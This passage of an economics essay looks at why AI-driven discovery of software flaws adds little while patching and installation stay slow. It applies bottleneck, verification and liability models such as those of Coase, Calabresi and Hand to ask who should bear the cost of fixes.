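An enforced legal duty seems to be the best predictor of action. Flint replaced pipes under a court settlement, and Argentina's provinces get answers from companies that depend on them for access to oil and gas. A duty that nobody enforces achieves much less, as the websites show. An alert also needs an identified owner to act on it, but that isn't enough, since website owners are easy to identify and mostly do nothing.

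Fixes that would pay for themselves are made less reliably than one might expect. Millions of tonnes of methane escape, for example, although capturing the gas would be profitable on paper. Savings are most effective at prompting corrections when they are immediate and go to whoever makes the decision, as when an insurer refuses a claim. False alarms also do the most harm in these cases, because the decision-maker gains as much from a wrong finding as from a right one.

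Outside verification shows whether a repair worked and protects the accused, though it doesn't by itself make anyone act. A satellite can confirm that a leak has stopped, and an inspector can open a trench to look. The people Michigan accused of fraud had no comparable way to test the accusation before the state took their money.

These four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of each feature. Still, they make the slow patching of open source software less surprising, since a volunteer maintainer usually has no legal duty to write a patch and no money to gain from it.

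## Why does cheap discovery add little when later steps stay slow?

The simplest model has two steps, discovery and repair, and the slower one sets the pace. Let D be the number of flaws that finders report each day and R the number that maintainers can fix:

fixes per day = the smaller of D and R

growth of the backlog per day = D − R, when D is larger than R

Once flaws are reported faster than maintainers can fix them, finding more flaws doesn't increase the number fixed. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they released about three patches a day. In the model, doubling the reports would still have produced three patches a day, and the backlog would have grown by 39 reports a day instead of 18. If maintainers had managed four patches a day, fixes would have risen by a third.

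Extra reports can even reduce the number of repairs, because reading them takes time that maintainers need for fixing flaws. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month, and each report takes one hour to read and four to fix. The maintainer can read and fix eight reports in a month. If 30 arrive and the maintainer reads them all, only ten hours remain, enough for two fixes. The maintainer can avoid this by opening only eight reports, but the most serious flaw may be among the other 22.

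In other ways the model is too strict. The two steps don't always combine in fixed proportions, because a good report can speed up the repair, for instance by including a test.

### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a more flexible model to study how much automation adds to economic growth. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links."

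The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in the two-step model. Below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of one task. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the others.

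The arithmetic is easiest at an elasticity of one half. Let Y be total output, X the amount of discovery and Z the amount of everything else, while a and b are constants that reflect how much each matters:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

If each task earns what it contributes, discovery's share of total cost is s = aY/X, and the share of everything else is 1 − s = bY/Z. Now suppose that AI makes discovery free and unlimited. X becomes infinite, the term a/X disappears, and 1/Y falls to b/Z, which equals (1 − s) divided by the old output. Therefore:

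new output ÷ old output = 1/(1 − s)

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Making a task that accounts for 30% of costs free and unlimited would raise output by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43%. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where s is the task's share of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The result depends heavily on σ.

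| Elasticity | Gain from a free task with 2% of the cost | Gain from a free task with 30% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 192% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A motor factory provides a physical example. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over soldering motor cables and sped up that stage by 81% to 99%. The estimated output of the whole process rose by only about 5%, because the stage had taken a tenth of the time needed to make a motor. Even if soldering had taken no time, output would have risen by only 11%.

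Finding software flaws looks like the 2% case. In the earlier example of an accepted fix that cost $1,050, the computing that found the flaw cost $17. Drug development is closer to the 30% case, since discovery and laboratory work made up 29% of the total in the drug example.

The formula assumes that the people and money assigned to the remaining tasks stay the same. If those no longer needed for discovery moved to these tasks and were equally productive there, the gain in the 30% case would be 104% instead of 43%. Some security researchers could probably learn to write good patches. Few chemists could run a large clinical trial, but the money saved on chemists could pay for one.

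Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They base it on studies of how easily machines replace workers, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates. They also note that the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since the late 1990s, despite enormous growth in computing power. An elasticity below one would produce this pattern. This evidence covers whole economies and is a weak guide to any single industry. The elasticity is probably even lower for software flaws, because more reports can't replace a patch.

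### Why value moves to the steps that AI leaves alone

In the models so far, the steps differ only in quantity. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers quality, in processes where a mistake in any one task can spoil the product. It is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the simplest version, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together.

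Suppose a flaw has a 60% chance of being found before attackers use it, a 50% chance of then getting a correct patch and a 30% chance that a given user installs the patch in time. The user is protected 9% of the time. Perfect discovery would raise this to 15%, and perfect installation to 30%. Better discovery adds more protection when the other steps work well. If every user installed patches promptly, perfect discovery would add 20 percentage points instead of six.

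*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of each task depends on the hours spent on it, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the spare hours on the others and their quality rises.

For example, a maintainer has eight hours for triage, patching, testing and releasing. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. With two hours on each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does the triage at the same quality, the maintainer has 2.67 hours for each remaining task, and output rises to about 38. Output would rise even if the machine did triage only half as well as the maintainer. Each hour of patching now adds more to output,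 and in the model the worker's pay can rise. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time for strategy.

This good result depends on the machine freeing time for the person who does the remaining steps. When an AI company finds flaws cheaply, it gives volunteer maintainers more triage without freeing their time, because they rarely spent much of it searching for flaws. Mozilla fits the model better because it automated the checking and sorting of suspected flaws for its own engineers. The prediction about pay also assumes that somebody is buying the scarce work. A volunteer's patch may have become far more valuable to the banks that use it without earning the volunteer anything.

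Automating every routine task may also make workers worse at the tasks they still do. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers get better at one task by doing related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a group adds little. A maintainer who never reads reports, for example, might gradually get worse at judging where a program tends to break.

### When AI improves the ranking instead of the number

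AI can also help researchers choose which candidates to test first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model research as a search through a huge number of possible combinations, each of which costs money to test. A prediction tool estimates how likely each candidate is to work, and the researcher tests them in that order, starting with the most promising, until the next test is no longer worth its cost. Better predictions make success more likely and shorten the search.

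Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 100 of them are good, and a laboratory can test 20. If it tests them in random order, it finds two good ones on average. If an AI ranks the candidates and 40% of its top 20 are good, the laboratory finds eight. Adding another 1,000 candidates of the same quality, still in random order, would not increase the average of two, because the laboratory could still test only 20.

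Ranking and testing still depend on each other. A laboratory that can test only five candidates finds two good ones with the ranking and an average of 0.5 without it. The ranking therefore adds 1.5 successes when the laboratory runs five tests and six when it runs 20. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl warn that much of the gain may not appear without large investments in testing. In a later paper, *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), they find that overall productivity is especially sensitive to tasks with few workers. Triage in a small open source project seems to be such a task.

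A ranking also has to separate the good candidates from the rest. Claude rated nearly all the flaws it found as high or critical, so its ratings did little to help maintainers choose among them. In drug development, the most valuable ranking would predict which molecules will pass phase 2, where most of the money is lost.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. They compare the cost to automate a task, which falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more, with the cost to verify it, which falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As the gap between them widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check.

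They divide work into four zones. The examples below come from the cases discussed earlier.

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it cheaply** | Safe industrial zone: finding a crash that anyone can reproduce | Runaway risk zone: patching old code that has few tests |
| **AI doesn't do it cheaply** | Human artisan zone: replacing a lead pipe | Pure tacit zone: judging whether to redesign an ageing program |

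Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone, where a company that uses unchecked output keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm if the output is wrong. They expect profits to move to whoever has reliable data to check the output against, or is willing to guarantee the result and pay when it fails.

Catalini and colleagues assume that checking will stay expensive because it takes people's time. That seems too strong, since Mozilla's system checks each suspected flaw by running a test, without anyone looking at it. They also warn that an AI system that checks another may share its blind spots. That is a good reason to distrust a model's opinion of a patch, but whether a program crashes in a test doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

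People may also need to check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a process in which AI does several steps and a person checks only the last result. Suppose there are four steps between a suspected flaw and a finished patch, each check takes an hour, only the checks take time, and failed work is redone from the last check. If AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, checking every step takes 4.2 hours per patch on average, and checking only the end takes 1.2. If it succeeds 60% of the time, checking only the end takes longer, 7.7 hours against 6.7, because most attempts fail at one step or more.

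In this model, small improvements in AI add little until the chain becomes reliable enough, and then the effort spent on checking drops sharply. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the end of a long chain takes no more effort than checking the last step alone. This is doubtful for patches, because a maintainer may need longer to review a change when nobody can explain how it was made.

When real discoveries are rare, even a checker that is almost always right can accept mostly false ones. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) show why in *NOVA*. Suppose a checker accepts every real discovery and wrongly accepts 1% of the false ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are real, it accepts 90 false ones, and the resulting list is 92% real. Once the easy discoveries are gone and only 50 in 10,000 are real, it accepts about 100 false ones, and two-thirds of the list is wrong. The checker therefore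 has to improve as real discoveries become rarer, just to keep the list equally accurate.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Checking stops being the bottleneck when mathematicians write proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Avestimehr and colleagues treat this as close to perfect verification. A false proof almost never gets through, however many proofs an AI system produces.

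Checking used to be a bottleneck in mathematics too. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and a panel of 12 referees spent about four years on it before reporting that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check completely, which took until 2014. AI systems can now write such proofs, so a task that once took a team a decade is becoming much easier.

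People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Confirming the statement usually takes much less time than checking the proof.

Understanding is harder to speed up. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is to improve people's understanding of it, and that proofs are only part of this. An old example is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through well over a thousand cases. A computer check confirmed a version of the proof in 2005, but nobody has found a short proof that explains why four is enough.

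A backlog of proofs that nobody understands does much less harm than a backlog of unpatched flaws, because mathematicians can use a verified theorem in other proofs without understanding why it is true, and the delay doesn't expose them to attack. How much the slow step matters depends on what people want from the discovery. An engineer who needs to know only whether a formula is true gets most of the benefit at once, while a mathematician who wants to know why it is true may wait years.

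This success is hard to repeat in software. A theorem specifies exactly what must be proved, but few programs come with a precise statement of everything they should do. Only someone who knew what PHP is supposed to accept could tell which of the two range() patches was right. Writing such statements for old programs would add a lot of downstream work.

### Does finding flaws help if there are too many of them?

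All these models assume that a discovery is worth having once the later steps are done. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security specialist Eric Rescorla questioned this for software flaws. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, which endangers users who haven't installed the patch. The benefit is that attackers can't later discover the same flaw in secret. But if a program contains very many flaws, attackers would probably have found a different one anyway, so the patch prevents little.

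Suppose a program has 50 flaws and defenders have fixed 20 of them. If attackers find one of the original 50 at random, there is a 40% chance that defenders have already fixed it. With 1,000 flaws and the same 20 fixes, the chance is 2%. Rescorla looked for a fall in the rate at which people reported flaws in older software, which would suggest that the supply was running out, but found no clear evidence of one.

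Later studies gave a mixed answer. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that reports of flaws in the original code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, slowed over seven and a half years. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that attackers or researchers had kept secret and estimated that outsiders found only 5.7% of them in a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and found that someone else independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap, since secret flaws are the ones that others have so far failed to find.

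AI makes searching for flaws more worthwhile in two ways. Defenders can use it to find and fix a much bigger share of a program's flaws, as when Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Attackers who use similar tools will also tend to find the same flaws, which makes each fix more useful. But finding so many in Firefox suggests that even well-tested programs had far more flaws than people knew about, and nobody can yet say how many remain. A good test would be to scan the patched code again with an equally strong model and count the new flaws.

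Rescorla's concern about publication has become more serious where patches go uninstalled. Jones (2026) makes a related argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI across the economy, because every essential task has to improve, but may bring harm sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one. Similarly, users are safe from a software flaw only when finders have reported it, maintainers have fixed it and deployers have installed the patch.

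### The case that bottlenecks will fall quickly

Many AI researchers think economists overestimate how long bottlenecks last. Jones and Tonetti themselves cite several papers, including one by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which AI could lead to explosive growth by automating both production and research.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, has several objections to an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's model:

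- New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a general way, although companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks.
- The model does not separate AI research from other research, so it can't capture AI that improves itself.
- It has no digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- Its calibration relies on decades of past data, which may be a poor guide after the last few years of progress.

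Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. His first objection is most relevant to software flaws, but it is only partly convincing there. Research follows money, and companies sell tools that install patches automatically because large organisations pay for them. Volunteer maintainers have much less to spend, so the tools they need may come later, or only if somebody else pays.

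The version that Jones and Tonetti released later that month contains two scenarios. If automation continues as it has across the private economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones put growth in the fast scenario at 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even 13% is too low and predicts at least 30%.

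Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation help explain the disagreement. Each year since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in the private economy, a rate that would halve those tasks in about 40 years. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%, which would halve them in about 16 years. These rates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic".

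AI could also automate the slow steps of repair much faster than it has automated the average task. Newer models already write patches that pass the developers' own tests more often than older models did. Other steps are harder to speed up. A faster model doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year, and a hospital that can't interrupt its systems when it's busy has to wait for a quiet night to install a patch. Installation may therefore remain a bottleneck even if patch writing no longer is.

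### Where the next dollar should go

| Model | Where another dollar helps most | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of two capacities | Repair | When the backlog is gone |
| Weak links (Jones and Tonetti) | Tools for the tasks with the largest share of the cost, such as validating and reviewing | When tasks can easily replace each other |
| O-ring (Kremer) | The step most likely to fail, often installation | When the steps are about equally reliable |
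| Focus (Gans and Goldfarb) | Automating the chores of whoever does the scarce step | When that person has no other tasks to concentrate on |
| Prioritised search (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl) | Better ranking, along with more tests | When there is enough capacity to test everything |
| Cost to verify (Catalini and colleagues) | Tests, reproducible proofs and skilled reviewers | When machines can check the result, as in formal mathematics |
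| Plentiful flaws (Rescorla) | Faster installation, and searches thorough enough to fix most of a program's flaws | When finders and attackers tend to find the same flaws |
| Fast automation (Coey) | AI tools for the slowest step | When that step depends on elapsed time or on people's consent |

Under most of these models, it is better to spend on later steps while there is a backlog. In the earlier cost example, $100,000 of computing would produce another 20,000 candidate flaws but no more fixes. The same amount would pay for the maintainers' review of about 333 fixes that somebody had already checked and packaged. An AI company that wants to spend the money on discovery could still help by ranking its existing candidates better.

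They disagree more about whether to pay people or build tools. If AI will soon write and test patches reliably, money spent training reviewers for the long term may be wasted. If it takes longer, projects without reviewers will fall further behind. Paying existing maintainers for more hours seems reasonable under either view, because it helps immediately and doesn't require a long commitment. It works only up to a point, since few people know any one program well and some of them don't want to turn their hobby into a job.

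## Which party should bear the cost, according to economic theory?

Somebody has to pay for more checking, patching and installing. Economists mostly compare the possible payers by efficiency. An arrangement is efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of harm and prevention, whoever pays. An efficient arrangement can still be unfair to a volunteer.

### When the parties can bargain

The choice of payer matters less when the people involved can bargain easily. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase gave the example of a farmer whose neighbour keeps cattle. Adding a third animal to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the neighbour is legally liable for the damage, keeping the animal costs him $3. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so he loses that $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the animal only if it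 is worth more than $3 to him, so liability affects which of them is richer but not the number of cattle.

The same reasoning applies to a bank and its only software supplier. Suppose a fix costs the supplier $10,000 and saves the bank $20,000 in expected losses. A liable supplier makes the fix to avoid paying the $20,000. If the supplier isn't liable, the bank pays it between $10,000 and $20,000 to do the work. If the fix saved only $5,000, it wouldn't be made in either case.

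Coase also argued that stopping a harm usually hurts the party causing it, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms, not only to restrain that party. For example, forcing a volunteer to spend every weekend on patches would protect the software's users but harm the volunteer.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A volunteer maintainer can't do this with millions of users. Suppose a $10,000 fix would save each of a million users five cents, or $50,000 in all. The fix is worth making, but collecting each user's five cents would cost more than five cents. The maintainer doesn't know who the users are, because the licence lets anyone copy the code. And since everybody receives the patch whether or not they paid, each user does best by letting the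 others pay, which economists call free riding.

Bargaining also fails between vendors and paying customers, though for a different reason. Customers find it hard to judge how secure a product is (DFRLab, *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, 2024), so they can't reward a vendor that fixes its flaws. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) argues that consumers bear most of the harm from bad software, which leaves vendors with little reason to improve it.

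Coase observed that inside a firm, a manager's decision replaces many separate bargains. This helps to explain Mozilla's success with Firefox. Mozilla could move its engineers onto security fixes because it employed them, whereas a finder and an unpaid maintainer have no common manager.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

When bargaining is too expensive, the law can assign the cost to the party that would probably have agreed to bear it in a bargain. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed assigning it to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test of which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it, and to act on the result. Under this test, a court doesn't have to make the comparison itself.

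For software flaws, the answer depends on which cost is at stake.

The finder can prevent wasted triage at the lowest cost because it has the computing power to rerun a suspected crash and the records to spot its own duplicates. Anthropic, for example, could have spared maintainers some work by catching its duplicates before sending them. The finder is less suited to choosing the fix because the maintainer knows the program better.

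The maintainer can usually write or review the patch in the fewest hours, but that doesn't make the maintainer the best person to pay for it. A maintainer who earns nothing from a library gains little by weighing the cost of harm against the cost of prevention, and can escape the whole burden by abandoning the project. Users would then lose both the patches and the person who understood the code.

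The vendor that builds on free code seems to be the best candidate for much of the remaining cost. It chose the library, knows which of its products contain it, and can spread the expense across its customers through prices. It can also pay the maintainer, since one company can reach a deal with one volunteer much more easily than a million users can. But many vendors may use the same library. If 50 vendors each face $2,000 of expected losses from a flaw that costs $10,000 to fix, none of them will pay for the fix alone, even if each is fully liable to its customers. If they split the cost, each would pay $200 to avoid $2,000 of expected losses. So liability for vendors works better if they also have a way to pool their money.

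Only the user, or the organisation that runs the software, can install a patch or disconnect a vulnerable machine. A bank has staff to do this and can reasonably bear the cost of delay. A household can't judge patches, so automatic updates from the vendor are cheaper.

The attacker could prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking. Calabresi's rule would therefore put the whole cost on attackers if courts could find them and make them pay, but many are anonymous, abroad or out of money. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier argues that no single party to a typical attack should carry all the liability, whether the vendor, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker or the network's owner. He says the owner currently bears the entire cost.

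### The Hand formula

Courts more often decide whether a particular party was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for how much care is reasonable.

The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been on board, nearby tugs could have saved it. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the loss if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if he leaves out a precaution for which

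B < P × L

The court decided that someone should have been on board during working hours. It split the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, who was the victim, and two companies involved in moving the boats.

Suppose that fixing a flaw costs a company $10,000, including testing and release, and that a breach would cost everyone affected $500,000 in total. If there is a 1% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw, the expected loss is $5,000, less than the cost of the fix, so the company has no duty to fix it. If attackers then get AI tools that can find the flaw and write the attack, and the chance rises to 4%, the expected loss becomes $20,000. Leaving the flaw in place is now negligent, even if the company has changed nothing about its software. The duty begins at 2%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the fix.

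Hand allowed for such changes, noting that a barge is in more danger when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. Leaving it unattended can therefore be reasonable one day and careless the next.

The problem is harder when AI changes the chance of attack for many flaws at once. Suppose AI makes every attack four times as likely, and the company has 1,000 known flaws, each with the same costs as above, and can fix 100 a year.

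| Flaws | Chance before | Expected loss per flaw | Chance after | Expected loss per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% | $15,000 | 12% | $60,000 |
| 360 | 1% | $5,000 | 4% | $20,000 |
| 600 | 0.1% | $500 | 0.4% | $2,000 |

Before the change, the company had a duty to fix 40 flaws and could do it in five months. Now it has a duty to fix 400, which will take four years. Even if it sensibly starts with the worst, after a year it will still have 300 flaws that it ought to have fixed under the formula. Sistany describes the same effect: when outsiders become more likely to find every kind of flaw, the expected cost of the whole backlog rises while the capacity to fix it stays the same.

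A court would do better to ask whether the company fixed its flaws in a sensible order and hired more people while that was worthwhile. If the court judged each flaw separately, it would find the company negligent 300 times, however hard its engineers had worked. Fixing the 300 remaining flaws at $10,000 each would cost $3 million and avoid $6 million of expected losses, so the company should hire more engineers. But if every other company is also looking for engineers and the price of a fix rises to $25,000, hiring is no longer worthwhile for flaws with an expected loss of $20,000 each. The burden in Hand's formula therefore has to reflect the scarcity of people who can do the work.

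A workaround can also remove a company's duty to fix a flaw fully. Suppose a $1,000 workaround cuts the chance of an attack from 4% to 1%. It prevents $15,000 of expected losses, so the company should apply it. The full $10,000 fix would then prevent only another $5,000, so the company no longer has a duty to make it. This is reasonable for one flaw, but it also means that a company can keep adding workarounds and never shorten its backlog.

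Applied literally, the formula would be harsh on volunteers who write popular free code, because they would owe more as more people used it. If 100 organisations run a library and each faces a 1% chance of a $500,000 breach, the expected loss is $500,000, far more than almost any patch costs. Hand partly addressed this problem when he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". An attendant may sometimes go ashore, and a volunteer's free time presumably counts as a burden too.

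### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In the example with a 4% chance of attack, the company makes the fix under both strict liability and negligence. At 1%, it leaves the flaw alone under both rules. If attackers then strike, the company compensates the victims under strict liability, while under negligence the victims bear the loss.

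Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of the economics of liability, point out that negligence gives a careful company no reason to ask whether it should sell the product at all. In an example adapted from theirs, an app earns its maker $100,000 before security costs, needs $80,000 of reasonable security, and still causes $30,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, the maker gains $20,000 and sells the app, although society as a whole loses $10,000. Under strict liability, the maker would also have to pay for the harm, so it would not sell the app.

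Strict liability also spares the court from deciding what reasonable care was. For software, that decision would require estimating the chance of an attack, which is not well known and changes with each new AI model. Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for better precautions than a court would think of. There will probably be more claims, though each should cost less to settle.

However, strict liability can make victims careless. In Coase's example, a railway's engines set fire to crops. If the railway pays for every burnt field, the farmer doesn't mind whether his crop burns, and may plant more beside the track. Similarly, a company that expects full compensation after an attack has less reason to install patches. Many legal systems therefore reduce compensation when the victim has been careless.

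Strict liability also works badly for free software. Suppose a library is worth $1 million a year to its users and causes $30,000 of expected harm. A vendor that charged for it could pay for the harm and still make a profit. A volunteer who earns nothing from it would face a $30,000 bill and would sensibly withdraw it, and users would lose far more than they gained by avoiding the harm.

Neither rule works well when the liable party can't pay, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with few assets has little to lose from a large claim, so the threat of being sued gives them little reason to be careful.

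A precaution that costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 breach from 4% to 1% is worth taking because it reduces the expected loss by $15,000. But a company with $300,000 in assets can pay no more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $9,000, which is less than it costs.

- Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the company's expected payment from $12,000 to $3,000. It saves $9,000, less than the precaution costs, so the company skips it.
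- Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing after a breach. The precaution therefore saves the full $12,000, and the company takes it.

Negligence keeps this company careful unless its assets are below $250,000, in which case it would skip the precaution under either rule. Most volunteers would have far less than that, and any customers they have would collect very little after a breach. Making the vendor liable avoids some of these problems, although a small vendor can go bankrupt too.

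### Two models built for software

The general theory mostly treats one party as causing the harm and another as suffering it. But fixing a software flaw takes at least two parties, one to release a patch and another to install it.

*Security Patch Management* (Huseyin Cavusoglu, Hasan Cavusoglu and Jun Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that chooses how often to release patches and a customer firm that then chooses how often to install them. Each release and each round of installation costs money, and unpatched flaws cause damage that grows with time. The total cost is lowest when the two schedules match. If the vendor releases patches every month and the firm installs them every three months, the vendor pays for releases that don't protect the firm until the quarter ends, and attackers can study the published patches in the meantime.

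The vendor can share the cost of installation or the damage from attacks. Sharing the cost can align the schedules, because the firm installs more often when each round is cheaper. Sharing the damage through liability can't align them by itself unless they already match. This makes sense because a firm that passes part of its damage to the vendor has less reason to install patches quickly.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) considers a vendor that sets a price and many customers who decide whether to buy and whether to patch. The paper's short summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, gives two main assumptions. Patching takes time and money, so many users don't do it, and every user who doesn't patch raises the risk for the others because attacks spread between them.

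August and Tunca compare three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for damage from zero-day attacks, which happen before a patch is available. Under patch liability, the vendor pays part or all of the users' cost of installing patches. Under a security standard, the government sets a minimum level of investment in security.

Making software vendors liable for users' losses often does more harm than good. A vendor's liability grows with the number of users, so the vendor raises the price to limit that number, and people who would have benefited from the software go without it. Loss liability can help when the vendor has time to improve the product and zero-day attacks are rare enough, but a security standard can do better in those conditions.

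The best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are, how much patching costs the users, and whether the vendor can still change the product. August and Tunca (2013), in *Comments on Incentives To Adopt Improved Cybersecurity Practices*, give these recommendations:

| Situation | Patching is cheap for users | Patching is expensive for users |
|---|---|---|
| Existing product, few zero-day attacks | No extra liability | Share patching costs |
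| Existing product, many zero-day attacks | Share patching costs | No extra liability |
| Vendor can still improve the product, few zero-day attacks | Security standard | Security standard |
| Vendor can still improve the product, many zero-day attacks | Share patching costs | Security standard |

They add that enforcing a standard can cost so much that sharing patching costs is better. For free software, their earlier work favours a tax on use, which discourages people who would run the software without patching it. That seems impractical for a library that anybody can copy without registering, and it would also discourage careful users.

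Both models support sharing the cost of patching rather than the damage. But *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) found that liability can improve a monopolist's software when customers' losses differ widely. That condition is realistic for widely used software, since a hospital and a games shop may lose very different amounts from the same flaw.

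Some of the assumptions in these models fail when discovery is cheap. August and Tunca divide flaws into those that attackers exploit before a patch exists and those that the vendor patches in time. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are probably in neither group, since they still have no known patch and attackers may not know about them. Sharing installation costs doesn't help with these flaws, because users have no patch to install.

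The models also assume that the vendor who pays controls the code and can release a patch whenever it is willing to bear the cost. A volunteer maintainer can't recover that cost by raising prices and may not have more hours to give, at least at short notice.

Finally, more discoveries can move a product from one column of the table to the other. If installing a patch costs a firm $100, ten patches a year cost $1,000, but 200 cost $20,000. Automatic updates would have the opposite effect. AI's effect on zero-day attacks is unclear, since it helps both attackers and the people trying to find flaws first. A policy chosen for today's conditions may therefore be wrong in a year or two.

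### Should AI companies pay for the work their findings create?

The argument that they should pay has five premises:

1. A report creates work for a maintainer. This is plainly true, especially when the finder forwards raw candidates.
2. The maintainer can't cheaply refuse the work. This is mostly true, because the finder may publish the flaw after a set period, and ignoring a real report leaves users exposed.
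3. The AI company can reduce the work most cheaply. This is true of false alarms and duplicates, but much less so of the patch itself.
4. The AI company gains from the search. It does, because the findings advertise its models and it sells security tools. Users gain too, probably much more.
5. The AI company can pay. The large ones can, but a student who runs the same model at home often can't.

If all this is right, the company should be obliged to pay for the work instead of leaving it to volunteers. Some companies already contribute by choice.

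The main objection to such an obligation is that it would discourage the search for flaws. Sistany, who credits the point to Rescorla, observes that if knowing about a flaw creates a duty, the cheapest way to comply is to look less or record less. In the case of the $10,000 fix that prevents $20,000 of expected losses, the public gains $10,000 if somebody reports the flaw and the maintainer fixes it. But a finder who gets $500 worth of publicity from the report and has to pay for the fix will keep quiet, and the flaw will remain until an attacker finds it.

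Sistany thinks a duty of this kind can work only if a third party has an independent record of what the finder knows. US federal agencies offer a precedent. Their systems automatically report flaws to a government dashboard, and under the 2026 directive the deadline for a fix can start from that record. An agency that stopped looking would be noticed. No such record exists for AI companies. Anthropic's public ledger doesn't qualify, because Anthropic decides what goes into it.

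Charging finders only for the time that maintainers spend on false reports, say one hour and $100 per report, would avoid much of the problem.

| Share of reports that are real | Charge per real flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | $900 |
| 30% | $233 |
| 94% | $6 |

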